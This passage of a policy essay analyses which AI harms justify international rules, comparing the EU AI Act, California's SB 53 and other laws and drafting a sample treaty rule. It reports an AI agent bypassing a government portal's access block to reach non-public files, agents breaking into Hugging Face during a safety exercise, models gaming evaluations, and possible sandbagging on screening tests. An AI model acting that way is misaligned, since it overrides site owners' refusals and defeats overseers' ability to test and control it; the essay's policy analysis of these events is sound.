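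The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, about double the internet group's rate, the difference would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. The pooled estimate makes a very large benefit unlikely for beginners using models from mid-2025. It does not cover trained biologists, who could make better use of the same answers, or the more capable models released since.

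Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. That is much weaker evidence than a finding that the models do help. A government that cites biological risk in support of the sample rule should therefore present the rule as a precaution against a very large harm of unknown probability. It should not claim that AI has already made such weapons easy to build, or treat the trial as proof that AI can't.

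### Cyberattacks and the break-ins of 2026

A cyberattack by an AI agent has already crossed a border. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked its access to some information. The agent bypassed the block and reached non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". Officials concluded that the agent's contact with three other Australian websites had been normal.

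The delay was more worrying than the damage. Australian systems did not detect the breach, and OpenAI did not notify the government until 10 September, twelve weeks later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. It also lists earlier Australian breaches that did far more harm. One was a 2022 attack on the health insurer Medibank, which compromised the personal and health-claims data of about 9.7 million current and former customers. The government's own response may also have been slow, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts that show delays in Canberra.

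The July attack on Hugging Face involved many more agents, but it is weaker evidence of cross-border harm because one American company's agents broke into another American company. Hugging Face is headquartered in New York, though developers in many countries use its platform. Both incidents show that agents can get into systems their operators never meant them to enter.

Tests give a better idea of what the agents can do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines frontier models, reported in December 2025 that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, compared with roughly a tenth in early 2024. It had also tested the first model able to complete tasks that usually require ten years of professional experience. Models have improved since then. But a test task normally has a solution and may have no defenders, so a model that succeeds in a test may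 not succeed against a bank or a power grid.

The most expensive cyberattacks so far have fallen far short of a global catastrophe. In 2017, Russian military hackers aimed the NotPetya malware at Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, a thousandth of the $10 trillion threshold that Bostrom and Ćirković used for a global catastrophe. An attack might approach that threshold if it stopped electricity or payments in many large economies for weeks, which no attack has done, with or without AI.

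Cyberattacks are less global than some official figures can make them look. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites a count by the EU's cybersecurity agency to show that AI risks demand a global framework. The agency recorded 11,079 incidents in the year to June 2024, of which 322, or about 3%, affected several member states. The count covers all cyber incidents, whether or not the attackers used AI. An attack on one country can come from another, so the share with a foreign element is higher. Even so, most of these incidents call for better security within each country and ordinary police cooperation. Only the few attacks that could disable many countries at once are a reason to regulate the models themselves.

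### Loss of control

In the worst case, an AI system would act against its operators' wishes and nobody could stop it. If such a system copied itself to computers in several countries, a government could shut down the copies on its own territory and still be exposed to the rest. Some researchers think such a system could cause human extinction, a possibility that researchers also take seriously for engineered pathogens.

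The Medicare agent is a small example of unintended behaviour. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", and the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". A sceptic can call this an ordinary software fault, because the agent did not resist being switched off and the company could correct it. People who worry about loss of control reply that getting around a refusal in order to finish a task would be dangerous in a more capable system. Both descriptions fit the facts. The incident is good evidence that the behaviour occurs, but almost none about whether a future system could escape human control.

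Testing may not settle the question soon. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a good score may reflect a flaw in the test. The potential reach and severity of the harm therefore strongly support international rules, but the evidence that it is likely is weak. For a reader who thinks the worst case is impossible, this is a national risk, since companies and national regulators can handle the minor failures seen so far.

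### How long a safeguard lasts

A developer can add safeguards to a model it runs on its own servers and block customers who misuse it. Once a comparable open-weight model exists, people anywhere can run it without those safeguards. The time between the two releases roughly measures how long one company's or country's precautions can contain a dangerous ability.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The estimate uses an index that combines many capability tests, on which the average gap is 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's previous estimate was three months and 7 points. The lag is longer for cyber capabilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the best open-weight model on its cyber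 index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

These figures may understate the true lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen. It concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. If the same correction applied to Epoch's general index, the lag would be nearly eight months instead of four.

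Eight months is still much less time than it takes to negotiate a treaty, but it may be enough to prepare for some risks. A software company that was warned about a class of flaws could fix many of them in that time. Even the Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed unusually fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first authorisation in Britain. A national safeguard on closed models therefore gives more protection against cyberattacks than against engineered diseases. However, neither Epoch figure measures biological ability, and a model can be behind the frontier and still be dangerous.

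### Mass manipulation

Propaganda crosses borders easily, and AI makes it cheap to produce in any major language. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content. But an experiment usually holds participants' attention, while a real campaign has to compete with rival messages, friends and old loyalties. These results are therefore weak evidence that AI could swing an election, and even weaker evidence that it could do severe harm across the world.

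Manipulation would become catastrophic if it helped to start a major war. The same is true of many other causes of political conflict, from trade disputes to newspaper headlines, and a rule that covered them all would have no clear limit. Governments also disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and some would use an international ban to silence their critics. This risk suits lighter cooperation, such as sharing information about foreign campaigns and agreeing on how to label AI-generated material. The Strategic Foresight Group lists persuasion as one of four extreme risks, which is hard to defend on the present evidence.

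### Biased decisions and privacy

Biased systems can do serious harm inside one country. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, relying partly on a risk-scoring system that used nationality as an indicator. Journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. In Australia, 964 job seekers lost their income support because of errors in automated decisions, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. That system was automated but may not have used AI. The department responsible paused cancellations in July 2024, but 45 more people lost payments afterward.

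National institutions had the power to stop both systems without any foreign government's consent, though they were slow to use it and many people suffered in the meantime. An international rule would have added little unless it could force a state to protect its own citizens, which is a task for human rights law.

Privacy is harder to sort because a foreign company can collect data on a country's residents without operating there. The American firm Clearview AI gathered billions of photographs of faces from the internet, including those of many Europeans, to build a search tool for police forces. France fined it 20 million euros in 2022 and added a penalty the next year for not complying. European regulators could do little else to a company with no offices or customers in their countries. The harm crossed borders and a national regulator struggled to stop it, so it passes the tests of reach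 and self-defence, but it fails the test of size. Governments can reasonably respond by helping to enforce each other's privacy judgments, without a global authority over AI models.

Countries also weigh these harms differently. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a study of international AI governance documents, finds that national and regional context affects how sensitive people are to AI's effects on privacy, autonomy and non-discrimination. Bayer (2025) proposes an international AI organisation that would deal only with catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI and the rogue use of frontier systems. She expects a narrow mandate to make agreement easier because it avoids disputes about values. Her choice of the European Union as leader might undo some of that benefit, because other governments could suspect the EU of exporting its own approach.

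Bengio and colleagues divided risks in a similar way for a different purpose. The second edition of their report concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability and drops the first edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. They chose this focus partly to complement the UN's scientific panel, so it doesn't imply that they consider the omitted harms small.

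### Job loss

Job loss is hard to classify as a national or global risk. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that the benefits and harms of automation may fall unevenly on different groups. Within a country, the government can respond with taxes, unemployment benefits and retraining. But the Philippines, for example, has more than a million workers in call centres and other services for foreign clients. If American companies replace those workers with AI, no Philippine rule on the use of AI at home will bring the contracts back. Workers could lose jobs to AI even in regions where few people use it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

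The harm therefore crosses borders, and the affected state can only partly defend against it. Regulating it as a global catastrophic risk would still be a mistake. The Philippine workers would lose their jobs because foreign clients had found a cheaper supplier, as also happens when work moves to another country. Economists distinguish this kind of loss from pollution or disease because the client's saving offsets at least part of the worker's loss. If every such loss justified an international restriction, governments could restrict almost any foreign competitor. Development aid and support for new industries would be better responses. Economists also disagree about how many jobs AI has displaced so far, so forecasts of worldwide unemployment are still weak evidence.

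### Dennis and colleagues' nine policy areas

Another approach is to sort by governance task instead of by harm. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) assume that international cooperation is complex and costly and that many AI issues do not need it. They ask which policy areas would gain most from it, using four factors that give states a reason to cooperate: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven governance capacity (some states lack the staff, money or equipment to regulate alone), and interoperability (systems and rules in different countries need to work together).

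They then apply these factors to nine areas of data, computing and model governance, and find strong benefits in five and lower or mixed benefits in four.

| Policy area | What it involves | Benefit of international action |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of compute providers | Checks on companies that rent out the computing power for AI | Strong |
| Content provenance | Ways to show where a text, image or video came from | Strong |
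| Model evaluations | Tests of what models can do | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Collection and study of reports about AI failures and misuse | Strong |
| Risk management protocols | Procedures for finding and limiting dangers | Strong |
| Data privacy | Protection of personal information | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Records of where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Control over who receives advanced chips | Lower or mixed |
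| Bias mitigation | Reduction of unfair treatment by AI systems | Lower or mixed |

Later events support the rating for incident monitoring. Australia depended on OpenAI, an American company, to tell it about a breach of its own portal. A reporting deadline might have shortened the twelve-week wait, but only from the time OpenAI found the breach, in a review it began after the July attacks. The rating for compute providers also has a practical basis. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division are based in the United States but run data centres in many jurisdictions. A regulator in one country may need records that the company keeps in another, and privacy laws can restrict access to them even between close partners such as the United States and the EU.

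*What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the project's partners, concludes that states should govern the four weaker areas nationally or with less international involvement. But "lower or mixed" leaves room for exceptions. The Clearview case suggests that privacy regulators sometimes need help from abroad, even if a single world privacy law would be a poor idea.

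An area can have a strong rating without involving a catastrophic risk. Content provenance is the clearest example. A photograph's label of origin loses much of its value if it is unreadable on foreign platforms, so countries gain from using the same format. I-CONnect's *Governing A.I. Across Borders* makes this case for global cooperation, starting from the limits of Californian laws that require markers on AI-generated content and disclosure of training data. Fake images can ruin reputations and help fraudsters, but the case for a shared format, like the case for standard plugs and shipping containers, does not depend on a risk of millions of deaths.

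A matter can also score low on the benefits of internationalisation and still bear on catastrophic risk. Chip distribution was rated lower or mixed, although advanced chips are needed to train the models that could pose such a risk. One possible reason for the rating is that so few countries make the chips, and the machines used to make them, that a small group can act without a wide agreement.

Drafters can best use Dennis and colleagues' framework to choose where states should share work, and the test of catastrophe to decide where states may forbid something. Two of the nine areas, model evaluations and risk management, are essential to the sample rule, so the rule has some support from both the framework and the test. A shared label for AI-generated images has support only from the framework, which is enough to justify a technical standard but not a ban on foreign models. The framework's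 ratings are expert judgments from 2024 about incentives, and they do not measure how much harm cooperation would prevent.

### Local harms repeated in many countries

A small defect in a popular system can hurt many people. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If bad medical advice seriously injured one in 100,000 of them each year, that would be at least 7,000 people, spread over most countries. A campaigner could reasonably call this a global problem.

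Who should make the rule depends on whether each country can stop its own share of the harm, not on the total. If the French government orders the developer to correct its medical answers in France, French users are safer whether or not Brazil does the same. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, and conclude that individual countries struggle to impose effective constraints. But the count does not show how many of those incidents a national regulator could have prevented. More than 60% involved categories such as robustness, digital security, privacy and transparency, many of which fall under existing national laws.

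Small or poor states can fairly object to this reasoning because they may have the legal power to protect their people but lack the practical means. A developer that would obey an order from the United States might ignore the same order from a country with two million customers, or leave its market. A poor country may also lack the experts to notice that a system is biased. Shared test results and joint action by several small markets would address these weaknesses while leaving each country free to set its own standard of fairness.

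Local harms can become a global risk if they have the same cause and happen at the same time. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights on several continents. No AI was involved, and most systems recovered within days. But if hospitals, banks and power companies in many countries came to depend on one AI model, a single failure could disable them all at once, and countries that would normally help their neighbours would need help themselves. A drafter should treat that as a possible global risk, though each state can reduce its exposure by requiring essential services to keep a backup.

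### Slow, cumulative harms

The definition of global catastrophic risk refers to an event, but some harms build up without one. People might gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose the skill, and eventually the power, to make them. The end result might be as hard to reverse as a catastrophe, even though no single day of the decline would look like one. Bengio and colleagues class effects on human autonomy as a systemic risk, along with effects on the labour market.

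Climate change shows that a slow harm can need international rules. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a country can't keep out the warming that other countries' emissions cause. Dependence on AI doesn't spread this way. Norway can keep human judges deciding its court cases whatever Sweden does, as long as it continues to train lawyers.

Competition weakens this answer. A country that keeps people in charge of its companies or armed forces may fall behind rivals that do not, and may then give up its limits on automation. A race of the kind described earlier would strengthen the case for an international agreement. The race is still mostly conjecture, but governments could test for it by tracking whether countries with stricter limits lose investment or relax their rules. Until such evidence appears, slow harms are a good reason for states to share research and statistics,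 but a weak reason to restrict foreign models.

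## Writing the scope: which harms and which systems

Setting the scope of an international AI rule takes five choices: which harms it covers, how large a harm must be to count, which AI systems it applies to, whose systems those are, and what the people responsible for them must do. These choices depend on one another. For example, a duty to report accidents can reasonably apply to many systems, but a power to block a release needs tight limits on the harms and systems it covers.

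Four existing laws offer wording to copy or avoid: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. New York rewrote its law on the Californian model after SB 53 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which closely tracks the other two states' definitions and thresholds, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

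| Choice | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Differences in New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Systemic risk" to the EU market, health, safety, rights or society | Help with weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, escape from control | Little or none |
| Minimum size | "Significant" impact | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Little or none |
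| Systems | General-purpose models, with systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | General-purpose models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Same threshold |
| Actors | Any company that places such a model on the EU market | Any developer at that scale, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | New York exempts research at its own universities |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish a safety framework and test summaries, report incidents within 15 days | Reports within 72 hours; Illinois adds yearly independent audits |
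| Reach of the harm described | Regional | Local or national | Local or national |

### Which harms

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' wide use, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The definition covers large harms within the region, so a chatbot that distorted public debate in France and Germany could meet it without affecting anyone outside the EU. A disaster elsewhere would count only through its effects on Europe.

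EU lawmakers used broad language because they were protecting their own residents and could not foresee every way a new technology might hurt them. In an international rule, the same words would cover almost anything. A government could object to a foreign model because it eliminates jobs or because of its answers about a disputed border, and call either a harm to society.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Its safety chapter names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*). The case for treating manipulation as a global risk is much weaker than for the other three. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

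SB 53 instead names three kinds of conduct by a model: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, and evading the control of its developer or user. A list like this suits an international rule better, because an official who wants to restrict a model has to point to something it does. However, none of the three has to cross a border, so a chemical attack on one town would qualify.

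SB 53 doesn't hold developers responsible for information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, and a treaty could use the same test. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. In a treaty, every country would want that exemption for itself, and the rule would then not cover some of the actors best able to cause a catastrophe.

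Another way to define the harm is to set red lines, which are flat prohibitions on things an AI system does or is able to do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, leading American and Chinese scientists agree on five: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks, and deception. The list dates from a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent signatories asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, and left the exact list to them.

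Negotiators can set red lines without forecasting deaths, and scientists from rival countries have been able to agree on such lines. But the short labels used for red lines also cover trivial cases. Developers already use models to write code for later models, which is a kind of AI improving AI, and a program that bluffs at poker is deceptive. Each red line therefore needs a description of the dangerous version and a test for it, which makes it much like a clause in SB 53.

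Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends putting agreed red lines into "off-the-shelf" treaty texts that governments could adopt quickly after a crisis. After a disaster, governments may well accept limits on AI that they would refuse today. They may also accept much looser wording, which is a good reason to write the limits on scope into the draft beforehand.

### How large a harm

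California's minimum is low, since a serious train crash could injure more than 50 people. Bostrom and Ćirković marked a global catastrophe at 10 million deaths, 200,000 times California's number of casualties, or 10 trillion dollars, 10,000 times its figure for property damage. SB 53 also doesn't require the harm to reach a second country. This is acceptable in a state law that mostly makes companies publish information, but in a treaty, the same minimum would bring foreign inspectors into events that one country's emergency services can handle.

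California's figure also shows how arbitrary such numbers are. An earlier analysis by a California State Assembly committee described a version of the bill that required more than 100 victims. The enacted text requires more than 50 and gives no reason for the number.

An international rule that sets a damage threshold in money should also state that a loss in the value of equity does not count, as California and New York both do. Otherwise, a market panic about a foreign model could become a ground for restricting it. A frightening incident can cut a company's market value by billions in an afternoon, and because California's SB 53 counts intangible property, a lawyer could try to claim that fall as property damage if the law did not exclude it.

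A drafter can also combine several modest measures of harm. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which governs computer failures at financial firms. Its criteria include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, losses above 100,000 euros, and effects in at least two member states. Those amounts are far too small for a global catastrophe, but the last criterion is worth borrowing because it adds an explicit cross-border requirement, which the American laws lack.

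A reasonable minimum for the sample rule is a million deaths or a trillion dollars of damage, across at least three countries. This is a tenth of the 2008 threshold. Forecasts of such events could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and a rule that began at 10 million deaths would miss many attacks that turned out worse than expected. Auditors can measure how much help a model gives an attacker, but not how many people would die as a result. Negotiators therefore have to apply the minimum when they choose which kinds of attack to test for. They would include a disease that spreads between people and leave out nerve gas.

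### Which systems

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review its definitions every year. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold does well on the first two and fairly well on the third, because large training runs show up in chip orders, power use and cloud bills. This may be why the figure of 10²⁶ has lasted. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the figure to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

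Unfortunately, computing power measures what went into a model and not what the model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If their methods improve by a factor *g* each year, the computation needed for a given ability after *t* years is

computation needed today ÷ *g*ᵗ.

If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years. The requirement will drop below the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ after about two years and one month. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a fixed level of language-model performance halves roughly every eight months, or close to threefold a year, with a range of five to fourteen months. Over three years, that range implies a reduction of between sixfold and 150-fold, so a drafter cannot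 rely on a fixed schedule of cuts to keep the threshold up to date.

Equally capable models would fall below a dollar threshold even sooner, because chips get cheaper as methods improve. New York's original law applied only if the computation for training also cost more than $100 million, but legislators dropped that condition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. If methods became three times as efficient each year and chip prices stayed constant, a $100 million training run would cost $3.7 million after three years.

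A fixed threshold also covers more and more ordinary models as training runs grow. Epoch AI counted over 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. Two years earlier, GPT-4 was the only model at about that scale. The EU does let developers argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk.

Altered open-weight models are another gap. SB 53 counts the computation for both the original training and a developer's later changes, but it treats someone as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough computation themselves to meet the threshold. A group that downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards using little computation therefore seems not to be covered. The European Commission's guidelines leave a similar gap, because someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original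 training computation.

The obvious remedy is to define systems by what they can do. SB 53 itself states in its findings that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks. But a regulator would have to test a model to find out whether the rules apply to it. A cheap screening test could solve much of this problem. Developers would give their models a published set of questions on biology and computer security, and only models that scored above an agreed level would go on to the full audit. Some developers might train a model to underperform on the screening test, so the compute threshold is still useful as a backstop.

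The EU instead lets the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk. One of the criteria is high impact on the market, which is presumed if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Because this measures popularity, a widely used but harmless model would meet the test, while a dangerous model with few customers would not.

### Whose systems

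Lawmakers use revenue thresholds to spare small companies. SB 53 requires a safety framework only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, though smaller ones still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about their models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law. The five it names (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft) are all American or American-owned.

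A revenue threshold applies only to foreign companies in a country that has no domestic companies large enough to meet it. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) discusses a bill that the British government has still not introduced. The paper lists as an advantage that frontier rules would put the burden on international companies and not on smaller British start-ups. This is a reasonable argument, since most frontier developers are based outside Britain. But a foreign government could quote the passage as evidence that the bill was meant to favour local firms.

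Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model GLM-5.3, reported revenue of about 312 million yuan (about $45 million) for 2024. A start-up of that size can publish a model that anyone in the world can use. If small developers cannot afford an audit, governments can pay for it. Caputo and colleagues suggest offering open-weight developers free evaluations and safety certification, which would lower the burden on them while still testing their models.

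Exemptions can favour insiders more openly. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, but not a university in New Jersey or Toronto doing the same work. Universities do not train models at this scale, so the clause does outsiders almost no harm today. Any research exemption in the sample rule should apply wherever the research is done.

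A law also needs some connection between the developer and the regulating country. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Caputo and colleagues propose covering companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. This could cover a laboratory with no British customers, which matters for open-weight models. It also claims very wide authority, because a pandemic started anywhere could harm Britain. Under their proposal, Britain would rely on assurances from foreign regulators where possible and keep direct action for emergencies.

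### Which duties

The American laws mainly require disclosure. California requires large developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their test results. Developers can set their own standards within broad headings. Illinois adds an annual audit of whether a developer keeps to its published plan. The law firm Akerman compares this to securities law, because on its face it gives the state no power to judge which models are good or bad. A developer with a weak plan could pass the audit. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

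The sample rule forbids release until a model passes a test. That makes it stricter than any of the three state laws, so it needs a narrower definition of harm. It also applies too late to catch a system that escapes its operators before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. SB 53 makes large developers send the state summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. A treaty that covers loss of control would need a similar duty.

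Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) propose a treaty with graded duties in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. A framework convention, such as the UN's 1992 climate convention, sets common aims and procedures and leaves specific commitments to separate protocols, so states can settle urgent matters first. The proposed first protocol would cover threats to global public safety, mainly weaponization and loss of control, and would sort AI systems by the risk they pose to the world.

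| Assessed global risk | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restriction; each country regulates as it wishes |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop it until adequate safeguards exist |

The lowest tier makes the case for narrow scope part of the treaty itself. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also want restrictions to be proportionate to the risk and to limit state sovereignty as little as possible. They expect that if AI advances slowly and safety research goes well, national governments could handle most systems, with shared rules only for matters such as protecting powerful models from theft.

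The boundaries between the tiers are the weak point. The proposal cites nuclear power, where the chance of severe core damage must typically be below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance from known parts and past failures, but nobody can yet do this for an AI model. Where scientists disagree, the proposal would have regulators use the most conservative estimates in a reasonable range. Estimates of extinction risk from AI run from almost nothing to more than one in ten, so this could move nearly every frontier model into the upper tiers. Cass-Beggs and colleagues reply that strict treatment would give developers a reason to improve the measurements. In the meantime, the joint laboratory would have a monopoly on the most valuable systems, and countries outside it could fairly call that technology denial.

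### When an incident becomes international

Countries also have to decide which accidents to tell one another about. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria, applied in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does existing law exclude it, as it may for military systems?
3. Did it involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of a model's parameters, or loss of the developer's control?
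4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that officials should assess them together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the incident goes straight to international coordination, even if nobody has been hurt yet. The other answers lead to coordination, a milder alert, or no international response.

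Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases. Five warranted coordination, including a cyber-espionage campaign in which a group linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code. Two warranted an alert, and three warranted no action, including an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, where AI's role was unconfirmed. Ten cases are too few to show how often the criteria would lead to the wrong response, and other assessors might have judged the cases differently, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge.

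The exercise did expose a serious gap in existing law. Most of the reporting duties in SB 53 and the AI Act begin only after harm has occurred, although developers are usually the first to see a danger and often cannot see the harm that follows. GCSP lists theft of model weights (a model's trained parameters) among the incidents that SB 53 makes companies report. But the enacted definition covers such a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company that discovers its model has been copied may have nothing to report if it knows of no victims. International health rules avoid this mistake with smallpox by requiring notice to the World Health Organization after a single case.

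The criteria are too broad for deciding what states may prohibit. Under them, sexualised fake images made with the chatbot Grok and psychological harm to chatbot users also warranted international coordination. Neither case reached the fourth of five severity levels in any category of harm, so the result depended on adding up many smaller injuries. The sixth question is the most useful for a prohibition, because a harm can appear in fifty countries and each can still contain it alone.

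### Two drafts of the sample rule

A broad version of the sample rule might read:

> No company with annual revenue above $500 million may release or import an AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP until the national authority concludes from an audited test that the model poses no significant risk to public safety or society.

A narrow version needs more words:

> No one may release or import a covered AI model until an accredited auditor in any member country certifies that it does not give serious help with a listed attack. A general-purpose model is covered if it (a) took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, counting training by earlier developers, or (b) reaches the agreed score on the common screening test. Help is serious if it makes success substantially more likely than sources other than AI models would. The list may contain only biological attacks and cyberattacks that could plausibly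 kill a million people or cause $1 trillion of damage, across at least three countries.

Three imaginary models, all from abroad, show how the two versions differ.

| Model | Broad version | Narrow version |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot from a large company, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Useless for attacks, but worsens delusions in a small share of users | Covered; the authority may block it | Covered; passes the test and goes on sale |
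| Open-weight science model from a start-up earning $40 million, 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Gives serious help with a pandemic virus | Not covered | Covered by the screening test; fails |
| Coding assistant from a company earning $800 million, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Harmless, and too weak at hacking to reach the screening score | Covered, unlike an equally capable domestic rival earning $100 million | Not covered |

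The science model is the strongest argument for the narrow version. It is the only one of the three that could contribute to a global catastrophe, yet the broad version excludes it because it falls below the thresholds for both computation and revenue. It could reproduce an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP three years earlier. The narrow version formally covers it, but its developer could still publish it from a country that has not joined, and people in member countries could download it.

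The broad version makes the coding assistant's developer pay for an audit that its domestic rival avoids. The developer must also satisfy an authority that can refuse approval on almost any ground, because the rule never defines what counts as a risk to society. Under the narrow version, the importing country must accept a certificate from any member's accredited auditor, and its officials make no separate decision that could favour a local firm.

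The companion chatbot is a harder case because the narrow version lets it through even though it hurts people. The importing country doesn't need a treaty to require warnings, set an age limit or ban the product under its own consumer law. But a poor country might lack the staff to notice the harm, and its citizens could wrongly take the certificate to mean that the chatbot is safe. Auditors should therefore have to state on the certificate that it covers only the listed attacks.

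### What narrow scope leaves out

Governments of poorer countries often have other priorities, and may care more about access, lost jobs and biased foreign systems than about a forecast of engineered pandemics. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite figures showing that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, against up to 91% in Europe. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors. Other countries need these governments to participate, because a rule against misuse works badly if capable developers can move to countries that stayed out. The Future of Life Institute expects many countries away from the frontier to make their participation depend on a share of AI's benefits.

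Defenders of narrow scope can reply that a treaty with few restrictions may still offer many benefits. The proposed framework convention has separate protocols on access to AI, on global public goods such as vaccines, and on sharing the income from AI. But rich countries could sign the protocol on safety and ignore the rest. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer offers a better arrangement. From 1990 its members ran a fund that paid the extra costs poorer countries faced in giving up the banned chemicals. An AI agreement could likewise bind poorer members to its restrictions only for as long as richer members pay for testing centres and access to AI.

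Adding inequality or job loss to the list of harms that justify import bans would hurt poorer countries. Countries with the largest markets would gain the most from this power, and they could shut out developers in India or Kenya on grounds that no test can settle. A short list also makes agreement easier. GCSP finds that American state laws and Chinese rules already converge on reporting serious incidents quickly, far more than the two countries' rules do on speech or privacy.

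The other main objection is that a narrow rule may miss a catastrophe that develops slowly. Cass-Beggs and colleagues concentrate on clearer risks and mention the gradual loss of human control only in a footnote. SB 53 could not cover such a process because its definition requires a single incident. The narrow version of the sample rule could not cover it either.

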